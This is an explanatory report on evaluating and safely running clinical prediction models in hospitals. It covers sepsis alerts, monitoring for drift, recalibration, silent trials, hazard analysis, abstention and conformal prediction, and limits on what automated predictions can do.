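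The people who respond to an alert may matter at least as much as the score that triggers it. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) tested a system in a UK hospital that simply sent abnormal vital signs to a response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, had specialist nurses review its model's scores remotely. The risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower at hospitals with this program than at Kaiser hospitals that did not yet have it. Both results fit this view, but neither comes from a randomised trial.

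RWJBarnabas also trained its clinicians, which may have helped them notice deteriorating patients without an alert. The New Jersey researchers attribute the benefit to the combination of training, awareness, alerts and response teams. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, credited the partnership around the algorithm and said the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm."

Some of the fall may have had causes other than the program. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after adjustment for differences in patients' risk, so about a quarter of the apparent benefit came from a change in the mix of patients. Adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the records, and staffing, treatments and admission policies can also change during a rollout that takes years.

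The way the researchers chose the high-risk group could also lower its death rate without saving anyone. Suppose 1,000 patients pass the threshold before the program and 231 die. After training, nurses check vital signs more often and catch brief abnormalities that put another 331 patients over the threshold, of whom 5% die. The high-risk group now has 1,331 patients and 248 deaths, so its death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, though every patient has the same outcome as before. There is no evidence that this happened in New Jersey, and risk adjustment would remove part of the effect. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid the problem.

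Deaths in hospital can also fall because more patients die elsewhere. A response team may recognise that a patient is near the end of life and help arrange hospice care. In Subbe's study, orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135 after the alerts began. The Kaiser and electrocardiogram studies counted deaths within 30 or 90 days, including those of patients who had left hospital.

Researchers could measure how much the score itself contributes by giving hospitals the same response teams and training but randomly assigning them different scores. If a simple score worked as well as Epic's index, a hospital could get the same benefit without buying a complex model.

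### Harms that the results leave out

Most of these studies count benefits more fully than harms. The results for COMPOSER, TREWS and the pharmacist alert cover only patients with sepsis. They would miss any allergic reactions, bowel infections or kidney damage in patients without sepsis who were given antibiotics because of an alert.

Unneeded antibiotics could make an alert look better. Treatment can count toward the definition of sepsis, so treating mildly ill patients may add some of them to the sepsis group and lower its death rate.

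The New Jersey researchers checked for one unwanted effect and found no significant rise in transfers to intensive care. But response teams saw 122 more patients for every 1,000 high-risk stays (a rise from 25.3% to 37.5%), which would take 61 more hours if each visit lasted half an hour. That time may be well spent, but it could also delay care for patients who never passed the threshold, and a study that includes only high-risk patients would not measure that delay.

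Diverted care could bias the comparison in the Stanford study. If a nurse leaves a patient with a score of 64 to attend a meeting about a patient with a score of 66, the first patient may get worse. That patient is in the comparison group, so the harm would make the alert look more effective.

Of the ten evaluations of machine learning systems that Kosmidis and colleagues reviewed, eight relied on nurses to act on the output. The reviewers recommend that future studies measure nurses' workload, the number of alerts and how often staff override them, as well as patients' outcomes. Hospitals already record deaths and antibiotic prescriptions for every patient, so researchers could also report these for whole wards, including patients the model never flagged.

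## Studies of models over time and methods of monitoring them

A trial of a model's alerts measures whether they helped patients during the trial. Hospitals may then use the model for years while their patients, tests and treatments change. Drift is any such change that alters how well a model performs. It can happen within weeks, as it did when COVID-19 reached US hospitals, or so slowly that no single month looks unusual.

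### What causes drift

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after the first COVID-19 cases.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise came from cancelled operations, which removed many healthier patients from the wards. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off alerts, the share of patients who did would have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 410 a day, so the remaining patients must have set off more of them.

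Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained about the number of sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, say in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Their explanation is plausible, but the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were false. Many of the patients were in real danger, but switching the alerts off could still have been right, because nurses had little time to answer them and hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections.

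Changes in record-keeping can also cause drift. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* followed models for heart failure and stroke trained on records up to 2013. Their AUROC declined gradually at first, then fell quickly between October and December 2015.

Laboratory changes can have smaller effects. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In March 2023 it switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) estimates that after 18 months the new results would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about 1% of patients. The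 effect would have been larger if the model had relied more on this test.

How often doctors order a test can matter more than how the laboratory performs it. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death within two weeks. When two hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for heart damage, the researchers detected no shift in the data. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease.

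The effect of new treatments is harder to isolate. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Patients became sicker by the model's measures, with the average predicted risk rising from 5.6% to 7.6%, but the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Better surgery and aftercare probably explain much of this, but the figures do not show which improvements mattered.

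An update to imaging software can improve one model's performance and worsen another's. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested three breast cancer models on ultrasound data from an updated version of the software. Two performed better than they did on data from the old version, and one performed worse.

Live data can also differ from the data researchers used to test a model. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. They ran it at Michigan for a year with its scores hidden from staff, then repeated the predictions for the same patients using the hospital's research database, where the records were more complete.

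| Patients | Source of data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 |
| 2020–21 | Live records | 0.767 |

The small fall in AUROC from the first row to the last therefore came from the live data rather than the passage of time, although it could be due to chance. The average squared error of the predicted risks, however, rose mostly with time. It went from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two years in the research database, and was 0.189 with live data.

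A model can change the care that produces its own data. In an intensive-care unit in Bern, Switzerland, researchers are testing a model that warns of circulatory failure. *A global log for medical AI* reports that laboratory testing increased after the model's alerts. One of the tests measures lactate, which is both an input to the model and part of the definition of circulatory failure. Extra tests could therefore change later scores and reveal circulatory failures that would otherwise go unrecorded. However, the alerts may not have caused the extra testing, since a patient's decline could prompt both the alerts and the tests.

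### Long-run studies of calibration

Models often still rank patients well by risk when the probabilities they predict have become wrong. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built models from the records of patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) compared seven modelling methods and found that calibration worsened for all of them, though less for random forests and neural networks than for regressions.

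*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a Polish study published in 2026, helps explain why a model's ranking of patients by risk can stay accurate over time. It used an intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020. After adjustment, 15 of 37 associations between patients' characteristics and death changed significantly over the period. Yet a model built on earlier patients still ranked later ones well, because the changes partly cancelled out. Its main fault was predicting too many deaths overall.

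Some models keep working well for years. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) examines SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts who will need emergency hospital care in the next year. A version trained on 2014 data worked about as well in 2017 as in 2015. But scores that the researchers calculated once and never refreshed gradually became less accurate as people's health changed. A hospital may therefore be able to keep the same model for several years, as long as it keeps recalculating the scores.

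Drift affects care when it moves patients across a treatment threshold. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested an intensive-care sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 on patients admitted in 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 with sepsis, the model would miss one more case than before and raise seven more false alarms. In contrast, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that the calibration of sepsis and delirium models changed, but the models were no less useful when the researchers weighed true alerts against false ones.

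The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* found that few studies followed a model for more than a year, so evidence about longer periods is limited.

### Layers of monitoring

A hospital can check for faults at five levels. The first three give the fastest warnings because they do not require data on patient outcomes.

| Question | Example of a fault | When it could become visible |
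|---|---|---|
| Is the model running? | A data connection fails | Minutes to a day |
| Are its inputs complete and plausible? | A laboratory changes its test kit | Hours if data are missing, months if values shift slowly |
| Has the distribution of scores moved? | Alerts surge in a pandemic | Days to weeks |
| Are the predictions still right? | The model misses more sepsis | Weeks to more than a year |
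| Are patients better off? | Staff stop acting on alerts | Months to years |

Checking that a model is running matters because a nurse who sees no alert cannot tell whether the patient is at low risk or the model has stopped. The *C. difficile* model at Michigan failed to run on 10 of 356 days because of a problem with a data feed. In 46 hospital stays, the highest score calculated from live data differed by at least 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) from the one later calculated from the research database. In 41 of these stays, the model had failed to run on many days. Counting the scores would reveal such a failure. For example, a model that scores 500 patients every 15 minutes should produce 2,000 scores an hour.

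Checking inputs can reveal a fault before it affects predictions much. Clalit's monitoring system detected the changed enzyme results in mid-2023, within months of the switch to the new kit. But a system that reported every discrepancy would overwhelm the people running it. At Michigan, 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed at least once between the live records and the research database, but only 20% differed more than 1% of the time. It makes sense to focus monitoring on the inputs that most affect the score.

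The distribution of scores can reveal changes that no single input shows. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues compared the model's output over the latest 14 days with its output on earlier patients and found a shift in April 2020. They had found none when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years.

Combining scores from several hospitals can hide a problem at one of them. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated drift at four sites that used the same imaging model. Monitoring the combined scores caught 55% of the batches with drift, while comparing each site with its own past caught 86%. The site-by-site method also raised false alarms on about 14% of the batches without drift, compared with about 7% for the combined scores.

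A change in scores does not show whether the model has become less accurate. Scores should rise if patients are sicker. They can also stay the same while the predictions become less accurate. If a new treatment halves deaths but the model has no input for it, patients will get the same scores as before, and the model will predict twice as many deaths as occur.

A hospital has to wait for outcomes to check whether a model's predictions were right. It may know within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but SPARRA's predictions take a year to check. Finding out whether a model helps patients usually takes even longer, because it requires a comparison with similar patients treated without the model.

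### Telling drift from chance

Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a month and its model normally catches 60 of them. The number it catches will vary by chance from month to month, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 cases. If sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, the model will catch about 50 cases, roughly two standard deviations below normal. But even with sensitivity still at 60%, it would catch 50 or fewer in about 3% of months.

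In a hospital with 20 cases a month, a fall in a model's sensitivity from 60% to 50% would reduce the average number of cases it catches from 12 to 10. That difference is within ordinary monthly variation, which has a standard deviation of about 2.2 cases. Even with no drift, the model would catch 10 or fewer cases in about one month in four.

A model's errors are harder to detect when the condition is rare. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery* tested a model of deaths from infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, on 123 patients treated between 2018 and 2026. The model predicted that 27.3% would die within 180 days, and 34.7% did. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −2.4 to 18.8 percentage points, so even eight years of data were not enough to show whether the model was underestimating deaths.

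A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart makes better use of small numbers by adding up departures from the expected count over successive months. Each month, the hospital subtracts the number of cases caught from the expected 60, then subtracts a small allowance for chance. It adds the result to a running total, which goes back to zero whenever it would become negative. The Bern researchers used an allowance of half a standard deviation and a warning level of four standard deviations, which would be about 2.5 and 20 cases in this example.

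| Month | Cases caught | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 51 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 52 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 51 | 6.5 | 22.0 |

No single month is more than two standard deviations below normal, but the total passes 20 in the fourth month, so the chart gives a warning.

A lower warning level would reveal the fault sooner but produce more false alarms. The following figures are approximate averages for a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%.

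| Warning level, in standard deviations | Time between false alarms | Delay with 100 cases a month | Delay with 20 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 3 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 4 months | 12 months |

If each chart gave one false alarm every three years, a hospital that kept 50 such charts for different models and wards would get more than one false alarm a month. At a warning level of four, the hospital would get one about every seven months.

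These calculations assume that the hospital knows the model's normal sensitivity. The Bern researchers used the chart to look for changes in how much accuracy differed between groups of patients, and they had to estimate the normal level and its variation from only two periods. An estimate from so little data could easily be wrong, and the chart would then give too many warnings or too few.

A chart can also miss a change that is small or brief. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) simulated a gradual loss of fairness in models, most of them from outside health care. Of the 12 models that the chart had not flagged near the start, it flagged five after seven or eight steps and never flagged the other seven. One of those seven exceeded the accepted limit, but too briefly to trigger a warning.

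### When staff have already changed the outcome

All these methods become less reliable once staff act on the predictions, because each illness that staff prevent looks like a false alarm. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses this problem for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, since staff may arrange extra follow-up for those at high risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can cause harm even when its AUROC stays steady or rises.

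The most direct way to check a model's predictions is to withhold its alerts for a small random group of patients and compare the predictions with what happens to them. In a hospital with 100 sepsis cases a month, withholding alerts for 5% of patients would include about five cases a month, so collecting 100 would take 20 months. At a sensitivity of 60%, about 60 correct alerts would not reach staff. If one correct alert in 50 saves a life, about one patient would die as a result. The check could save more lives than that if it revealed a fault that was harming many other patients, but the patients whose alerts were withheld would bear the risk and might never know about it.

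A hospital could reduce the risk by withholding alerts only for patients just above the threshold, but it would then learn little about patients at the highest risk. Withholding alerts is easier to justify before anyone knows whether they help. A trial is comparing care with and without the Bern model's alerts, so the researchers also have data on patients whose care the model did not influence.

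*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines another remedy, statistical adjustment. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of returning to hospital, and staff arrange follow-up for 60 of them. If 12 of the other 40 return, the prediction looks right for that group. If only eight return, the model may be overestimating the risk, or staff may have chosen the 60 patients who seemed most likely to return. The hospital can adjust for how staff chose patients only if its records contain their reasons. This approach doesn't take care away from any patient, but a mistaken assumption could hide a fault that keeps harming people.

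Doctors can also read a sample of patients' charts and judge whether each alert was reasonable when it appeared. This can identify some patients whose treatment prevented the predicted illness, but it is slow. If each chart takes half an hour, reviewing 50 a month takes 25 hours of doctors' time. Reviewers also disagree, particularly about sepsis, and knowing the outcome can influence their judgement. The review should also include patients without alerts, to find cases that the model missed.

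*A global log for medical AI* describes a small pilot in Ho Chi Minh City in which alerts about worsening tetanus went to a doctor who was not treating the patient. That doctor assessed the patient, and the staff providing care did not see the alerts. This keeps alerts from influencing treatment, but it creates an ethical problem if the reviewing doctor sees a patient in danger and has to decide whether to step in.

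### Recalibration and retraining

If a model still ranks patients well but the risks it predicts are all too high or all too low, the hospital can recalibrate it without rebuilding it. The simplest method multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. By 2011, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 7.6% when only 2.8% of patients died, so recalibrating it would mean multiplying the odds by about 0.35. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a recalibrated risk of about 8%. The ranking and the AUROC would not change. Since the hospital has to estimate only one number, it needs far fewer cases than it would to build a new model.

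If the importance of individual inputs has changed, this kind of recalibration does not help, and the model needs retraining on newer data. Davis and colleagues advise hospitals to update models when performance changes quickly, not only on an annual or twice-yearly schedule. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. However, they report that it raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. This is hard to believe, because it implies that the unchanged model's AUROC was 0.56 or lower, so their result only weakly supports retraining after a detected shift.

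Retraining a model too readily can introduce new errors. *A global log for medical AI* describes a New York model that predicted missed appointments and became less accurate during severe weather. If the clinics had retrained it on a week of storms, it might have overestimated missed appointments once the weather improved. Automatic retraining also needs people to maintain it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* warns that software for filling in missing data may need updating along with the model.

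Retraining can also make a model worse if staff have been acting on its predictions. The previous version of SPARRA had been in use since 2012 or 2013, and family doctors could see its scores. Liley and colleagues built a new version that was better at finding high-risk people. Among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more later needed emergency care than among the old version's top 50,000. But the new version was trained on records in which doctors might already have helped the people the old version flagged.

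Suppose 1,000 people share a risk factor and 300 of them would need emergency care without extra help. The old model gives each a 30% risk, so doctors provide extra help and prevent half of the emergencies. The records now show 150 emergencies, and a new model trained on them gives these people a 15% risk. If doctors help only people with a predicted risk above 20%, they will stop helping this group, and emergencies will return to 300. Retraining on those results would raise the predicted risk to 30% again, and the cycle could repeat each time the model is updated.

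Liley and colleagues did not measure how much the old scores had changed care in Scotland, so they warn of a possible harm. They suggest showing doctors the higher of the old and new scores. In this example, doctors would still see 30% and keep helping the group. Using the higher score slightly reduced both AUROC and calibration. It would also preserve some of the old model's mistakes, because a person whose risk really had fallen would keep the old, higher score.

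## Engineering assessments: silent running, hazard analysis, abstention and fallback

A hospital cannot wait years to learn whether a new or retrained model is safe. Before launch, it can run the model without showing anyone the results, work out how the model could hurt a patient, and limit what the software may do. It also needs a plan for when the model fails.

### Silent running

In silent running, a model scores real patients as their data arrive, but staff do not see the scores. This tests what a study of old records leaves out, including live data feeds and the software that prepares the inputs.

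*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a silent trial kept a broken model from affecting patients' care at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. The doctors hoped it would spare other infants painful tests. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients without showing its predictions to the doctors treating them, and it flagged every kidney.

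| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the original images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after converting the image files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The main cause was a change in file format, from JPEG for the original images to PNG for the new ones. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data, but adding age and the side of the affected kidney to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team fixed the image processing, retrained the model and ran a second silent trial instead of moving on to a clinical trial.

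Doctors would probably have noticed a model that flagged everyone, but smaller losses of accuracy are harder to spot. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on old records, partly because some data in the hospital's research database were not available to the live models. The paper recommends basing the final decision to launch on the silent results rather than the earlier ones.

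Silent running also lets a hospital estimate the workload from alerts. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke's innovation institute works out the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to assess each one before it shows a model's output to staff. When Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's second sepsis model silently, 13.6% of predictions in a patient's first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. At a hospital with similar results, many of the alerts would probably go to the emergency department.

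A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts, so a hospital needs a further test with staff even after a perfect result.

### How long to run a model silently

If a hospital checks n independent cases and finds no serious error, such as a model using another patient's blood test, the 95% upper bound on the model's serious error rate is about 3/n. This is because a model with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no such error in n cases, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 300 cases with no serious error, the rate could still be 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 such cases. If the hospital finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

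When estimating the miss rate, n counts only patients who had the outcome, so it grows slowly. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes roughly a month of silent running with 375 chest X-ray examinations, 38 of which came before a deterioration. Even if the model had caught all 38, its true miss rate could have been about 8%. The month was still useful because it showed that deterioration was half as common as in the earlier test data (10.1% compared with 20.3%), which would lower the PPV.

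Repeated data from the same patient add less information than the same amount of data from different patients. The second silent trial in Toronto included 75 images of blocked kidneys, and the model's sensitivity was 99%, so it missed about one. If the images were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 6%. But they came from only 28 children, and counting each child once gives a bound of about 17%.

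The bound also applies only to conditions like those during the test. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run of a model that predicts children's length of stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The run covered 1,052 admissions from January to June, so it could not show how the model would perform in autumn. A hospital that needs a model sooner could launch it after a shorter run and keep checking cases through the first winter.

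### A hazard analysis for a sepsis alert

A hazard analysis considers errors that have not happened yet as well as those measured during silent running. In England, two NHS standards cover this work. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than compliance, but recent changes in the law allow future versions to bind both care providers and software suppliers. Focus groups in 2025 told NHS England that the standards lack rules for governing AI. A consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

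The main working document is the hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers' logs to track each hazard through detection, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring. The following log for a sepsis alert uses invented ratings from 1 to 5, with severity first and likelihood second.

| Failure | Initial risk | Safeguard | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data feed stops and no scores appear | 4 × 3 = 12 | An alarm sounds when the number of scores per hour falls, and charts display "no score" | 4 × 1 = 4 | Duty IT manager |
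| The software treats a blank oxygen field as room air | 4 × 4 = 16 | The software withholds the score until staff fill in the field | 4 × 2 = 8 | Records lead |
| The model does not flag a patient with sepsis | 5 × 4 = 20 | Nurses keep up routine checks whatever the score | 5 × 3 = 15 | Chief nurse |
| Alert silencing hides a later true alert | 4 × 3 = 12 | A sharp rise in the score ends the silence | 4 × 2 = 8 | Sepsis lead |
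| A false alert leads to unneeded antibiotics | 3 × 5 = 15 | The alert asks for an examination and offers no drug order | 3 × 3 = 9 | Pharmacy lead |

The team should take the likelihoods from data where it can. At Michigan's rates, for example, the model would miss 16 sepsis cases in every 1,000 encounters. The team should also test each safeguard before lowering a rating. For the first safeguard, it could disconnect the data feed in a copy of the system and time how long someone takes to phone the wards.

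Some safeguards create new hazards. If the software withholds a score because the oxygen field is blank, a very ill patient may have no score while the nurse is too busy to enter the reading. This hazard needs its own entry in the hazard log.

The risk of missed sepsis is still rated 15, so someone has to decide whether the hospital can accept it. Patients whose sepsis the model misses would have had no alert without it either, so the added danger is that staff check them less. But the rating depends on the team's starting point. If the team treats the nurses' routine checks as already in place, the initial risk is lower and the safeguard doesn't reduce it further. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, by Safehand, a company that trains people in the standards, reports much confusion over the terms "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in NHS England's template.

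### What the scores can hide

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method, adds a third score, for how hard a failure is to detect, and multiplies all three. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* applies it to an AI step in a clinical workflow and gives these scores for three causes of a faulty prediction.

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
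|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Staff notice quickly when a computer breaks down, but a prediction from an unreliable model looks the same as a good one. This difference in detection accounts for most of the gap between the first and last rows.

The products look more exact than they are. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2025) used published studies and expert opinion to score faults in health data. Data corruption scored 8 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 8 for detection, a product of 384. Failures of data integrity, a category that includes unnoticed corruption, scored 9, 8 and 3, a product of 216. The experts rated the second fault as more severe and more common than the first, but it ranks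 much lower because they thought it was easier to detect. Multiplying can also rank a rare but fatal fault (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) below a moderate one (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), so a team should review every fault that could kill someone, whatever its product.

FMEA covers failures of individual parts, but patients can also be harmed when every part works as designed. Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) start with the losses people want to avoid, then examine who or what controls each step and what information they get back. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a model that a Dutch hospital was running silently at the time to predict late-onset sepsis in premature babies.

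They examined three actions: the software raising an alarm, the doctor ordering a blood culture, and the doctor diagnosing and prescribing. Each can be missing, unnecessary, too late or too early, and the alarm can also sound too often. They found 12 ways for these actions to become unsafe. One of them, ordering the culture too early, can happen when nothing has broken, so a list of broken parts would miss it. The researchers note that a culture may turn positive only once the disease is well advanced, so a correct early alarm could lead to a negative test, and the doctor might then wrongly rule out sepsis.

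The analysis depended mainly on published articles and conversations with two people who had helped build the model. It left out nurses and parents for simplicity, although a nurse may be the first person on a ward to see the alarm. A hospital can check for such gaps by comparing its analysis with other evidence. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) did this in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* for two hospital teams' analyses of antibiotic use. They observed the work, showed the findings to other health professionals and compared them with the hospital's incident reports.

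### Models that decline to answer

A safeguard can also be part of the model. The sepsis model COMPOSER compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data are too unlike those examples, perhaps because many tests are missing, it labels the case indeterminate and makes no prediction.

In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) used records from two health systems to test an algorithm that can abstain from making a prediction. It abstained in roughly 20% of prediction windows for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with sepsis. In most of the groups tested, it abstained at every relevant time for only 1% to 3% of patients with sepsis.

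In intensive care at a hospital that had not supplied training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one every 70 minutes instead of six an hour. But PPV rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. With the same number of true alarms, the drop in false alarms would have raised PPV to nearly 70%, so either true alarms also fell or the two measures count alarms differently. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention.

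Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest sorting these results by cause, so that a patient with missing data might get more blood tests. Clinicians in Jabbour's experiment may have read a withheld prediction as a negative one, so a message such as "No score: examine the patient" would be safer than a blank space. A hospital could also review the model if the weekly share of indeterminate results rises.

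### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a statistical rule for when a model should decline to choose. Suppose a model predicts whether intensive-care patients will die, and a hospital wants the model's answers to include the true outcome 90% of the time. The hospital takes 19 past patients whose records the model wasn't trained on. For each patient, it calculates an error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what happened. If a patient died after the model predicted a 30% risk of death, the error is 0.70.

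The hospital then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 18th, because 90% of (19 + 1) is 18. If this error is 0.70, the model lists, for each new patient, every outcome to which it gives a probability of at least 30%.

| Predicted risk of death | Answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | Survives |
| 45% | Survives or dies |
| 80% | Dies |

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The error therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the cut-off, in which case the answer includes the true outcome. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will often give the answer "survives or dies". *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), a study of sepsis deaths, counts such double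 answers as abstentions.

The guarantee holds on average across patients from a population like the one that supplied the past cases, but not separately for each kind of patient. It can fail if the data change.

The gap between a model's success rate across all patients and its success rate for those who die can be very large. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of conformal prediction on 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 US hospitals. With one version, the answers included the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, almost exactly the target, but for only 16.1% of those who died. This is possible because deaths are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, a model whose answers include the true outcome for 879 survivors and 16 of the patients who died still reaches 89.5%.

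Setting separate cut-offs by predicted risk and outcome raised the figure for patients who died to 90.8%. But the model then gave both answers for 63.7% of patients, so doctors would have had to judge those cases without its help. You et al. also found that improvements in the combined results shrank or disappeared within individual hospitals, partly because coverage that was too low at one hospital cancelled out coverage that was too high at another.

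Changed data can break the guarantee altogether. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models of kidney disease on 400 patients from a hospital in India and tested them on 97 from Boston. Against a target of 90%, coverage was 80% to 98% on the Indian patients and 21% to 25% on the Boston ones. One model gave a single confident answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23 of them. The test was deliberately harsh, since 7 of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data, but it shows that a model can fail without ever declining to answer. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, found the same problem but less uniformly, with coverage of 84% to 100% in validation and 12% to 100% on later data.

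A hospital that uses conformal prediction should test the method on its own recent patients and report coverage separately for those who had the outcome. It should also use a separate check for unfamiliar data, which the conformal rule may not flag.

### Limits on what a prediction can do

Hospitals can also reduce harm by limiting the consequences of a wrong prediction. The mildest arrangement is for the model to provide only advice and a clinician to decide, but hospital policy can undermine this. Rismani and colleagues drew two versions of their diagram for the sepsis alarm. They showed doctors in control when they were free to ignore the alarm, but placed the software above them when the hospital required them to use it. If a hospital disciplines nurses for not following alerts, those alerts are in effect orders, even if the manual describes them as advice.

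Requiring a person to confirm each action adds protection if that person has the time and information to disagree. Limits on the size of automated changes work even when nobody is paying attention. For example, a hospital could let its staffing software change a roster of 22 nurses by no more than two without a manager's approval. If the forecast fails badly, the ward is two nurses short instead of ten.

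Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried to build limits into a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. With clinicians' help, they defined four hazards, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They retrained the system with a penalty for such choices. In 984,269 past treatment decisions, doctors made 21,489 of these unsafe choices. The original system would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

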